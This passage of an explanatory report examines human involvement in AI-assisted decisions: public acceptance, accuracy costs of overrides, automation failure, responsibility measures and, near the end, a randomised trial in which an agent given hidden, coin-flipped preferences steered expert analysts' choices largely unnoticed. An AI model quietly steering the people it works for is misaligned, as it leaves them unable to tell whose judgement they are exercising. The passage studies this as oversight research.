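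| Judged the images, then saw a suggested diagnosis | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

People trusted the decision less than a doctor's unaided decision in only one of the four combined versions, where the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis straight away. They did not trust it less when the doctor judged first. With highlighting, they trusted the decision more than with no AI at all, though not in the first experiment. These differences would explain why earlier studies disagreed, since "doctor with AI" can mean any of these versions.

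The differences are small, at most about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, and the participants were mostly students in their mid-twenties, who don't often see eye doctors. In the versions where the doctor judged first, the doctor also told the patient the result before turning to the AI, so the reassurance may have come from hearing the doctor's own opinion rather than from the doctor judging first. Schaffernak and colleagues also excluded 108 people who could not say correctly whether the doctor had given an opinion first. Including people who failed such checks hardly changed the results, but if so many readers miss the order in a short text, a worried patient could easily miss it in a consulting room.

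Participants liked the idea of two independent opinions, but the order in which the doctor and the AI work does not by itself make their opinions independent. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors working with an AI system, checked 58 sampled cases. The AI's output contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first and 48 per cent when it went second, apparently because it anchored on what the doctor had entered. A hospital that advertises a second opinion should have the software produce it without access to the first.

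### Employees, applicants and citizens

Human involvement is less obviously attractive to the people a decision affects when the human might treat them unfairly. A patient can normally assume that the doctor wants them to get well, but an employee cannot be so sure of a manager's good intentions, and a job applicant may suspect that the recruiter prefers people from a certain university.

In the Quinnipiac University poll, 80 per cent said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, and 15 per cent said they would be willing. The Lego builders, by contrast, were keenest to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks. They had no job at stake, but they had experienced the arrangement, which the poll's respondents had to imagine.

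Being able to appeal to a person may not make an AI supervisor acceptable either. Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, reports a poll of a technology newsletter's readers. Given the option of answering that they might work for an AI boss, but only with human oversight and a right of appeal, 13.4 per cent chose it, while 85.4 per cent refused outright. Anyone could choose to vote, so the results are weak evidence about workers in general.

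Some experiments have found an advantage for AI over humans. Meyers also describes a 2026 study led by researchers at Zhejiang University, in which participants in China were more willing to voice honest opinions to an algorithmic leader than to a human one. The researchers linked this to a stronger sense of fairness and psychological safety. The advantage appeared in tasks such as evaluating performance, but not in emotional ones. An employee might therefore prefer to have software calculate a bonus but to talk to a person about a bereavement.

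Job applicants, like loan applicants, may disagree about whether they want a person to be able to change their score, depending on whether they expect that person to be prejudiced or understanding. An average satisfaction rating could hide some applicants' objections to having a person involved.

*Who lets AI take over* (2026), a cross-national study of willingness to hand socially important roles to AI, found differences of nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after accounting for people's views and feelings about AI. Women were less willing than men in every role, with the largest gaps in medicine and education. A government therefore cannot assume that American results predict how its own citizens would react to an automated benefits office. Unlike participants in the rash experiment, who could choose a different visit, citizens usually cannot choose a different office,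 so they may put up with an arrangement they would never have selected.

### What people want the human for

People affected by a decision may want a human involved for different reasons. They may expect better decisions, want someone they can appeal to, hope a person will treat them as an individual, or find a human presence reassuring whatever the human does. An organisation that misjudges which of these matters to them could pay for a person and still leave them dissatisfied.

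There is good evidence that people care about accuracy. In the rash experiment, participants responded strongly to the AI's performance. When explaining their first choice, 25.7 per cent mentioned it and 22.7 per cent mentioned the clinician. The German participants were also concerned about accuracy, worrying that a wrong suggestion would mislead the doctor. If accuracy were all that mattered, though, a clinician should add almost nothing to the appeal of a system that outperforms specialists. Bracic and colleagues randomised both the AI's performance and the clinician's involvement, so their data can be used to compare the clinician's effect at each level of AI performance.

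There is less evidence that people want someone to appeal to. The clinician in the rash experiment was popular without offering an appeal. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were, and each contributed. People therefore seem to care, among other things, whether someone is accountable for the result, but a correlation across 100 uses does not show that adding an appeal would make any one of them more acceptable. Some laws give people a right to human review, which may matter most to those who have just received a refusal.

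Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge favoured "uniqueness neglect" as the explanation, meaning the worry that an algorithm is less able than a person to consider what is special about a patient. The German results fit this explanation well, because the version people trusted least was also the one in which they felt most strongly that the provider would overlook their circumstances. But people who distrust a decision may rate everything about it more harshly, which could also explain why the two ratings moved together. In the first German experiment, the effect on uniqueness neglect was also no longer significant once the researchers included participants who had misremembered how the doctor used AI.

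By contrast, Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) found that more human involvement gave people a stronger sense of agency but had no significant overall effect on how much they trusted the AI or how respectfully they felt it would treat them. In their experiment on respect and dignity, *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust*, 103 participants read 20 short stories in which the reader used an AI tool, for example to design a logo for a pastry shop. In one version the reader chose among several logos and asked a designer friend for advice, and in the other the reader used the AI's single logo at once.

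This is weak evidence against the individual-treatment explanation. The readers imagined using the AI for their own purposes, so they were closer to delegators than to patients or applicants. Judging from the statistics, the main comparisons also included only 51 to 56 people, too few to detect a modest effect. Zinopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier study by Formosa and colleagues (2022) in which people judged medical decisions made about patients. Those participants consistently preferred human decisions and found AI decisions dehumanising.

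The remaining reason is reassurance, which is hard to separate from the others. Some participants in the rash experiment mentioned ease or comfort when explaining their choice, though far fewer than mentioned performance or the clinician. If people just want a friendly person in the room, a clinician who never looks at the AI's result would satisfy them equally well. That should worry hospitals, because patients would feel protected by a check that never happened. Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the experiment, warns in the University of Michigan release that clinicians will not always have the time, training or skill to oversee the AI for each patient.

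Researchers could separate these wishes by splitting up the clinician's job. One group of patients would meet a clinician who listens to them but has no say in the diagnosis. A second would not meet a clinician but would know that one had checked the AI's result. A third would get only the AI's diagnosis and a phone number for challenging it. If the first group were the most satisfied, it would be hard to argue that patients mainly value the check.

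### From imagined visits to real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who imagined a decision and never found out whether the diagnosis was right. Their answers can show which arrangement appeals to people beforehand, but satisfaction afterwards also depends on what happened. Someone who chose to see a clinician may come home annoyed because the visit was rushed. In the study by Formosa and colleagues, people trusted the AI's decision more when the outcome was good, which hints at how much results matter.

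Survey descriptions also make features easy to notice. Participants had to read a short list that included "Clinician present: yes", whereas Bracic and colleagues note that real patients rarely learn how well an AI system performs or who has certified it. A certificate that attracted people in the experiment won't affect patients who never hear of it.

Expectations can be wrong even when people know exactly what they are getting. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy for social anxiety, in which participants received feedback from either a therapist or an AI system. They expected to improve more with a therapist, but anxiety fell almost as much with AI. This comparison covers symptoms, not satisfaction, so participants may still have liked the therapist better. However, a health service that relied on their expectations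 would have greatly underestimated the AI.

What people do can also differ from what they tell pollsters. In a survey of 1,007 American adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), only 42 per cent were open to AI being part of their care, yet many respondents had already relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. They may object less to AI itself than to a hospital using it on them. Or they may have had no doctor available and had to choose between AI and nothing, a choice neither poll included.

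People's preference for human involvement could also weaken after they experience it. Like users whose feedback changes nothing, rejected applicants could leave a promised conversation with a loan officer angrier than before if the officer had no power over the result.

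## Weighing acceptance against accuracy and effort

An organisation that keeps a person involved because patients or customers like it may get worse decisions, and it has to pay for the person's time. Most experiments measure either how people feel about a design or how well it performs, so they can't show how much accuracy or staff time an organisation gives up for greater acceptance.

### Uptake and accuracy in the same experiment

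Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both. They had 292 people in Switzerland, mostly university students, forecast students' maths results, a task taken from the adjustment experiments. Before each block of five forecasts, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked estimates that differed by no more than two percentiles. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them freely.

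People who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66 per cent of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could. People who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their forecasts were less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4.

The loss in accuracy is only about 3 per cent of the average error. Nobody could forecast alone, so the 7-point gain in uptake measures only how many more people preferred a model to another person, not how many would otherwise have refused help. In the earlier student experiments, the right to adjust improved accuracy because it drew people away from their own, much worse forecasts. Here everyone started from an equally good estimate, and their adjustments made it slightly worse on average.

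Participants were also poor at finding the worst estimates. They changed 60 per cent of those off by at least 26 percentiles and 64 per cent of the rest. When they changed a very bad estimate, they moved it less than they moved the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". But an estimate is badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than the profile suggests, and participants had only the profile. A loan officer who can phone an applicant's employer has a better chance of catching such errors than one who, much like the participants, only rereads the file that the software has already processed.

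The participants still strongly favoured human oversight. When asked whether a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average rating of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They had received no feedback on their forecasts, so they could not know that their own monitoring had done more harm than good.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

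Whether combining a person with an AI system counts as a success depends on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two performed better alone.

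| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although creative tasks differed significantly from decisions. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest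 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

If that is right, a bank whose software outperforms its officers has the most to lose by letting them overrule it. However, in more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about averaging or routing. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain in these was 0.22, far from statistically significant.

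Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed only generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

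The larger shortfall does not show that people have become more of a hindrance as AI has improved. The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, and removing outlying experiments reduces the new figure to 0.20. The new analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems in it are probably weaker than those now in use. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, which is encouraging for designs that split up a task. But the researchers compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat this finding as one to test in future experiments.

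Combining a person's answer with an AI's is most likely to succeed when the two make different mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derived a limit for any rule that combines two answers based on each side's confidence. If the two sides' errors coincide too often, no such rule can beat the better side alone. For example, two radiologists who learned the same habits at the same hospital may gain nothing from pooling their answers. The limit does not apply to discussions that produce an answer neither side had at the start.

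The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one or the other, because people and AI made systematically different errors. The best results came from combining several people with several systems, which few clinics could do for every patient.

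*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure that takes less effort on ten datasets. A person and an AI system judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to the first person. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, but people who were shown its advice seldom changed their minds when it correctly contradicted them, whereas the second person tended to side with it. People who were shown the advice were better than the second person at rejecting it when it was wrong, but wrong advice that contradicted them was uncommon.

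### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a fairly good AI system can make a person less accurate if both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a loan officer sees late payments in an applicant's file and also knows that the applicant has a new job contract. In this invented example, late payments are three times as common among people who default as among people who repay, and new job contracts are four times as common among people who repay as among people who default. If repayment and default were equally likely to begin with, the odds are now 4 to 3 in favour of repayment, and the officer should approve the loan.

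The software's score is based entirely on the late payments and gives odds of 3 to 1 against repayment. An officer who treats the score as new evidence multiplies their own odds of repayment, 4/3, by the software's 1/3, gets odds of 4 to 9, and refuses the loan. This counts the late payments twice, because the officer's own odds already reflected them. An officer who distrusted the software and gave its score only a fifth of that weight would still have approved the loan.

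Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this problem in November 2026. It expresses evidence as the logarithm of such odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

combined evidence = person's evidence + β × AI's evidence

where β is trust, the weight the person gives the AI. A value of 1 means full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the loan example it is 1, because the officer had already read about the late payments.

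In this model, a person who allowed correctly for the overlap and gave the AI the right weight would always do at least as well as either the person or the AI could alone, so any loss comes from how the person combines the evidence. If the person ignores the overlap completely, a weak enough AI does harm whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust (β = 1), this happens when the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

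Kong and colleagues also give formulas for when the person should work alone, use the AI or leave the decision to it. For an officer who is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone, they produce these ranges:

| Overlap | Trust (β) | AI makes the officer worse if its accuracy is | Officer with AI does best if its accuracy is | AI alone does best if its accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Never | Up to 86% | Above 86% |
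| 50% | 0.5 | Never | Up to 84% | Above 84% |
| 90% | 1 | Below 77% | 77% to 81% | Above 81% |
| 90% | 0.5 | Below 74% | 74% to 81% | Above 81% |

With 90 per cent overlap, there is hardly any range in which the officer and the AI do best together. Lower trust protects the officer from a weak AI whose evidence is mostly familiar, but it loses some of the benefit of a strong one. Training the AI to supply what officers tend to miss can also improve their decisions, even if the AI becomes no more accurate.

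Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI system. In the 2,199 answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent with AI. But workers who used the stronger system, GPT-4o, reached 85 per cent, while GPT-4o alone reached 88. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, workers did about as well as the AI alone.

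The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. In a simulation, a rule that followed GPT-4o more often when it disagreed with the worker raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A similar rule for Llama lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes notice that it was poor, which the rule could not do.

These results support the model's account of trust better than its account of double counting. The estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice. An officer and a program that read the same loan file would share far more evidence. Both AI systems are also old by late-2026 standards. With a stronger system and the same officers, leaving the decision to the AI is more likely to be the best option under the model.

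### When overriding helps

A lender can judge its officers' overrides without estimating anyone's trust. Suppose the AI decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. An officer reviews all 1,000 and reverses 30 of the wrong decisions but also 60 correct ones, which leaves 100 − 30 + 60 = 130 wrong decisions. All numbers in the lender's example are invented.

In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer always makes it right, and reversing a right answer always makes it wrong. If the AI makes E errors, the officer overrides N decisions, and a share p of the overrides are corrections, then

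errors after review = E − pN + (1 − p)N = E + (1 − 2p)N

This is lower than E only if p is greater than one half, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are corrections. Only 30 of the officer's 90 overrides, or one third, were corrections, so overriding made matters worse overall. An officer who remembers those 30 may still believe that the reviews are useful.

The rule also shows how badly people overrode an AI in an experiment on detecting lies. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a system with about 90 per cent accuracy were right only 76 per cent of the time. In every hundred judgements, they must have changed roughly 14 more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Since the system made only about 10 errors per hundred, fewer than a third of their overrides can have been corrections.

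The lender could instead send the officer only the 200 applications about which the AI is least certain. If the officer gets 40 of these wrong and the AI gets 40 of the other 800 wrong, the total is 80 errors. That is fewer than the 100 the AI made alone because 60 of those 100 were among the uncertain cases. The officer's error rate on these cases is high, at 20 per cent, but the AI's was 30 per cent. If the AI's errors had been spread evenly, only 20 would have been among the 200, and sending those cases to the officer would have raised the total to 120.

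The threshold of one half applies when both kinds of error matter equally. Suppose a default costs the bank €2,000, while refusing a good customer costs it €400 in lost profit. If an officer changes approvals to refusals, and a share p of these overrides are corrections, the bank gains when p × €2,000 is greater than (1 − p) × €400. It therefore breaks even when one override in six is a correction. When the officer changes refusals to approvals, the bank breaks even when five in six are corrections.

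If all 90 of the officer's overrides turned approvals into refusals, the bank would avoid €60,000 in defaults and lose €24,000 in profit. Before paying the officer, it would be €36,000 better off, even though wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 130. But 60 people who would have repaid would not get their loans, and their losses do not appear in the bank's accounts.

### What people's time costs

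To compare the designs including the officer's time, suppose again that every wrong decision costs €2,000 and every review costs €40.

| Design | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 100 | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Officer reviews everything and may override | 130 | €260,000 | €40,000 | €300,000 |
| Officer decides the 200 least certain cases | 80 | €160,000 | €8,000 | €168,000 |

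Sending the uncertain cases to the officer saves €40,000 in errors, so it saves money overall if each review costs less than €200. Reviewing every application costs €100,000 more than using the AI alone, or €100 per application. A bank that wants to do this because customers like it can ask whether their goodwill is worth that much. A cheaper arrangement, such as a review for anyone who asks, might please them nearly as well.

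The table assumes that the officer's accuracy doesn't depend on the workload, which probably makes the second design look better than it is. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of risks, describes "verification fatigue", in which constant checking of AI output overwhelms people's attention and makes their decisions worse. Checking can also duplicate work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites an early study in which a system performed worse with computer support because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

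### What happens when the automation fails

The calculations so far have assumed that the AI keeps working. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about factories and power stations, where a person had to take over if the automatic controls failed. Fitts and the other psychologists had warned in 1951 that people are poor at watching machines. Bainbridge added that automation takes away the practice people need to step in.

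An operator who used to run the plant by hand and now only watches it gradually becomes inexperienced. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an emergency doesn't have that time.

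Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in monitoring. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can at most judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in training.

Later experiments broadly support the argument. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and others (2014), discussed by Jamieson and Skraaning, combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, where +1 means performance always improved with more automation and −1 means it always got worse. The average was +0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. People also tended to be less aware of what was going on when more of the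 task was automated.

The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two levels, the correlations were +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, although not all six tested a breakdown. This suggests letting people help choose actions if they may have to take over. But rank correlations don't show how much performance changed, and most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex plant, because its behaviour emerges from many interacting parts.

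For the lender, a failure might be an outage, or a recession that makes past repayment records misleading. Suppose practised officers get 20 per cent of ordinary applications wrong and officers out of practice get 30 per cent wrong. If the software is down for 2 per cent of applications, officers must decide 20 of every 1,000, and their lack of practice adds two errors. Having officers decide a random 100 of every 1,000 applications to stay in practice would add 10 errors, because they would get 20 of those wrong and the AI would get only 10 wrong.

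This would not be worthwhile, because the bank has better ways to keep its officers in practice. They can work on old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows, much as Bainbridge recommended simulators. Deciding the 200 uncertain cases also gives them practice while reducing errors. The tradeoff is very different for an aircraft, where one badly handled failure can kill hundreds of people.

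### When lower accuracy is worth accepting

A less accurate design can still produce better decisions overall if people would refuse to use the more accurate one. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators switched to manual control.

Suppose the lender's officers would get 200 of 1,000 applications wrong without software. Using the software for all 1,000 would prevent 100 of those errors if officers had to accept its decisions, and 70 if they could override them. Allowing overrides would therefore prevent more errors only if officers then used the software for more than about 1.43 times as many applications (100 ÷ 70). If they used it for half of their applications without the right to override and 80 per cent with it, the software would prevent 50 errors per 1,000 applications in the first case and 56 in the second.

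This increase is plausible, since about 1.5 times as many people chose the model when they could adjust it in the second of the earlier student experiments. A tight limit on adjustments might get most of the extra use with less harm to accuracy, because the size of the limit made little difference to how many people chose the model in that experiment. But if the bank can require its officers to use the software, it can't use higher uptake to justify letting them override it. It would have to show that customers would otherwise go elsewhere, or that applicants would benefit in some other way.

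Lower measured accuracy may also be acceptable when the person has facts that the system lacks, but then the overrides should include enough corrections to show this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Additional information helped to predict these judges' decisions, but not the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm. The better judges may have been picking out the relevant facts, while the others were distracted by irrelevant ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a right to override can help or harm depending on who uses it.

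A bank could therefore give more freedom to officers with a good record of overrides. The record would need to be long. Overrides that are right only half the time on average do not reduce errors, yet an officer who makes them has about a 25 per cent chance of being right in at least 12 out of 20. The bank should also ask officers to note the reason for each override. "The employer confirmed that the factory is closing" is more useful than "I had a bad feeling", because the bank can check it and perhaps add it to the file for other applicants.

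When a decision depends on values, a choice that counts as an error in the statistics may be what the person or organisation wants. After a flood, a bank may choose to lend to local shops even though it expects more of them to default. Software that only predicts repayment would classify many of these loans as mistakes. If the whole bank shares this aim, a standing rule is fairer than leaving the decision to individual officers, since a shop's chances would otherwise depend on which officer handled its application.

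A rule cannot replace the person when the decision depends on that person's own values. A program may correctly predict that one cancer treatment will give a patient the longest life, while the patient prefers a shorter life with fewer side effects. If the hospital measured success only by survival, choosing the treatment with fewer side effects would lower the program's success rate, but the patient would not have made a mistake.

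## Checking that the person has real influence

A patient's priorities or an officer's local knowledge can improve a decision only if the person who formally decides actually affects the result. A signature doesn't show that they did, and counting how often they reverse the AI's recommendations gives only a rough idea of their influence.

### Influence as leftover uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed measuring a person's causal responsibility by how uncertain the outcome still is to someone who knows everything the system produced. The officer's share of responsibility is zero if the software's recommendation is enough to predict the bank's decision every time, and 100 per cent if it is no help in predicting the decision.

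The model measures uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Z is the decision, p(z) is the probability of each possible result, and Σ means adding up over all the results. The unit is the bit. A decision that is equally likely to be an approval or a refusal has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always comes out the same has an entropy of 0. The person's share is

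Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Y₁ to Yₘ are the pieces of information the system gathered, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains once all of these are known. For software that only issues a recommendation Y, the formula shortens to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z).

Suppose the software recommends approval for half of the applicants and refusal for the other half, and the officer follows 95 per cent of the recommendations of each kind. Approvals and refusals are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

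−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The officer's share is therefore 0.29 ÷ 1, or 29 per cent. This is much more than the 5 per cent of recommendations that the officer reversed, because the recommendation gives no clue to which files those will be. With evenly split recommendations, other rates of following give these shares:

| Recommendations the officer follows | Officer's share |
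|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 86% | 58% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

The share also depends on the mix of cases. If the software recommends approval for 90 per cent of applicants and the officer still follows 95 per cent of each kind of recommendation, the share rises to 49 per cent, even though the officer reverses just as many. A bank should therefore compare shares only between officers or designs with a similar mix of cases.

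Careless deviations also count as influence. An officer who presses the wrong button in 5 per cent of cases gets the same 29 per cent share as one who reverses the software in 5 per cent because the payslips are forged. An officer who studies every file and always agrees with the software gets zero, as with a count of reversals. The share measures how far the decisions depart from what the software alone would predict, so a bank needs other evidence to judge whether the departures are good ones.

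Douer and Meyer also assume that the person and the system behave the same way over time and that there are enough records to estimate the probabilities. The first assumption fails if an officer gets tired in the afternoon. The result is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular refusal.

The model is most useful for separating authority from influence. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that classifies objects as targets. In one version, the weapon fires only if an operator authorises it, and in the other it fires unless the operator aborts. The operator has final authority in both versions and, in the model, the same share of responsibility, because Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who makes the best choice whether or not it requires pressing a button. Distracted or overloaded operators will behave differently under the two defaults. But even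 an ideal operator has a small share of responsibility if the weapon is much better at recognising targets, because the best choice is then nearly always to follow its classification. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because an organisation can give a person full authority but very little influence.

### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people behave as the model predicts and whether they notice how much they contribute. In the first experiment, 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. They judged from each rectangle's height whether it was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be taller. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict. For half of the students, the heights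 of the two kinds overlapped a lot, which made the task hard, and for the others they overlapped less. Everyone worked with two systems, one that was right 69 per cent of the time and one that was right 87 per cent.

After using each system, the students answered three questions about how much they had relied on it and how much it had contributed. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for felt responsibility.

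| Student's task | System | Share if the student acts optimally | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students felt more responsible when their measured share was larger, so they had a fairly good sense of where they contributed more. How responsible they felt depended even more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution.

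The gap between the optimal and the measured share was largest among students with the hard task and the accurate system. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but they took a share of 46 per cent and detected defects less well than the system would have alone. This is a reason not to treat a high human share as a target.

However, the person should sometimes have a large share even when the system is better. Douer and Meyer calculated what should happen if the accurate system were tuned to different priorities from the inspector's, so that it flagged nearly every defective item but also 65 per cent of the intact ones. The inspector's optimal share then rises from 12 to 73 per cent, although the system is just as good at telling the items apart. A loan officer should likewise have a larger share when the bank buys a score that its supplier tuned for a much more cautious lender.

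The students were well placed to judge their own contribution. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, and the system showed its verdict as a coloured square, which they could not confuse with their own impression of the rectangle. People who work with an AI agent rarely have either advantage.

### A coin flip behind the agent's opinion

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of expert analysts working with an agent. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent, published the research. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind the research, that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

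The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Participants delivered an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval, and a recommendation either to offer the service to all farms or to end it.

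The analysis required four choices for which the data gave no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them together with the final recommendation:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
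| Which farms the result should cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to all |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, and participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

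On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent then disagreed with them than if it agreed.

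The agent's opinion had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The agent may also have made people more willing to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate, but that 23-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

Even so, people may not have controlled the recommendation. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers predicted each participant's recommendation using only the sides the agent had been assigned on the analytical choices. They were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. If the earlier choices produce an estimate well above the board's threshold, little is left to decide at the end. A manager who carefully reviews only the last step could therefore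 miss most of the agent's influence.

The trial also shows that the ResQu share can overstate a person's influence. With evenly split opinions, a person who follows 86 per cent of them still has a share of 58 per cent. This is an upper limit, because the agent's code and explanations may account for some of the remaining variation.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

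Few participants mentioned the agent, but this is not clear proof that they were unaware of its influence. People asked to justify a statistical method usually give reasons for the method without saying who suggested it. Participants may also have been persuaded, in which case the view had become their own in the ordinary sense. Still, most of them would have chosen the opposite option if the coin flip had gone the other way, and a reader could not tell this from their explanations.

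Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong preference may reasonably accept the agent's choice to save time. The agent also seems to have done much of the work well. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, serious flaws in method or code affected 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. The researchers worry that many teams may use the same model with the same default choices, so that their reports would agree and look like independent confirmation.

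The sample was small and the cooperative was imaginary, so nobody had to defend the analysis to real farmers. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The late registration matters for the borderline result on the recommendation, but it could hardly explain a gap of 72 points.

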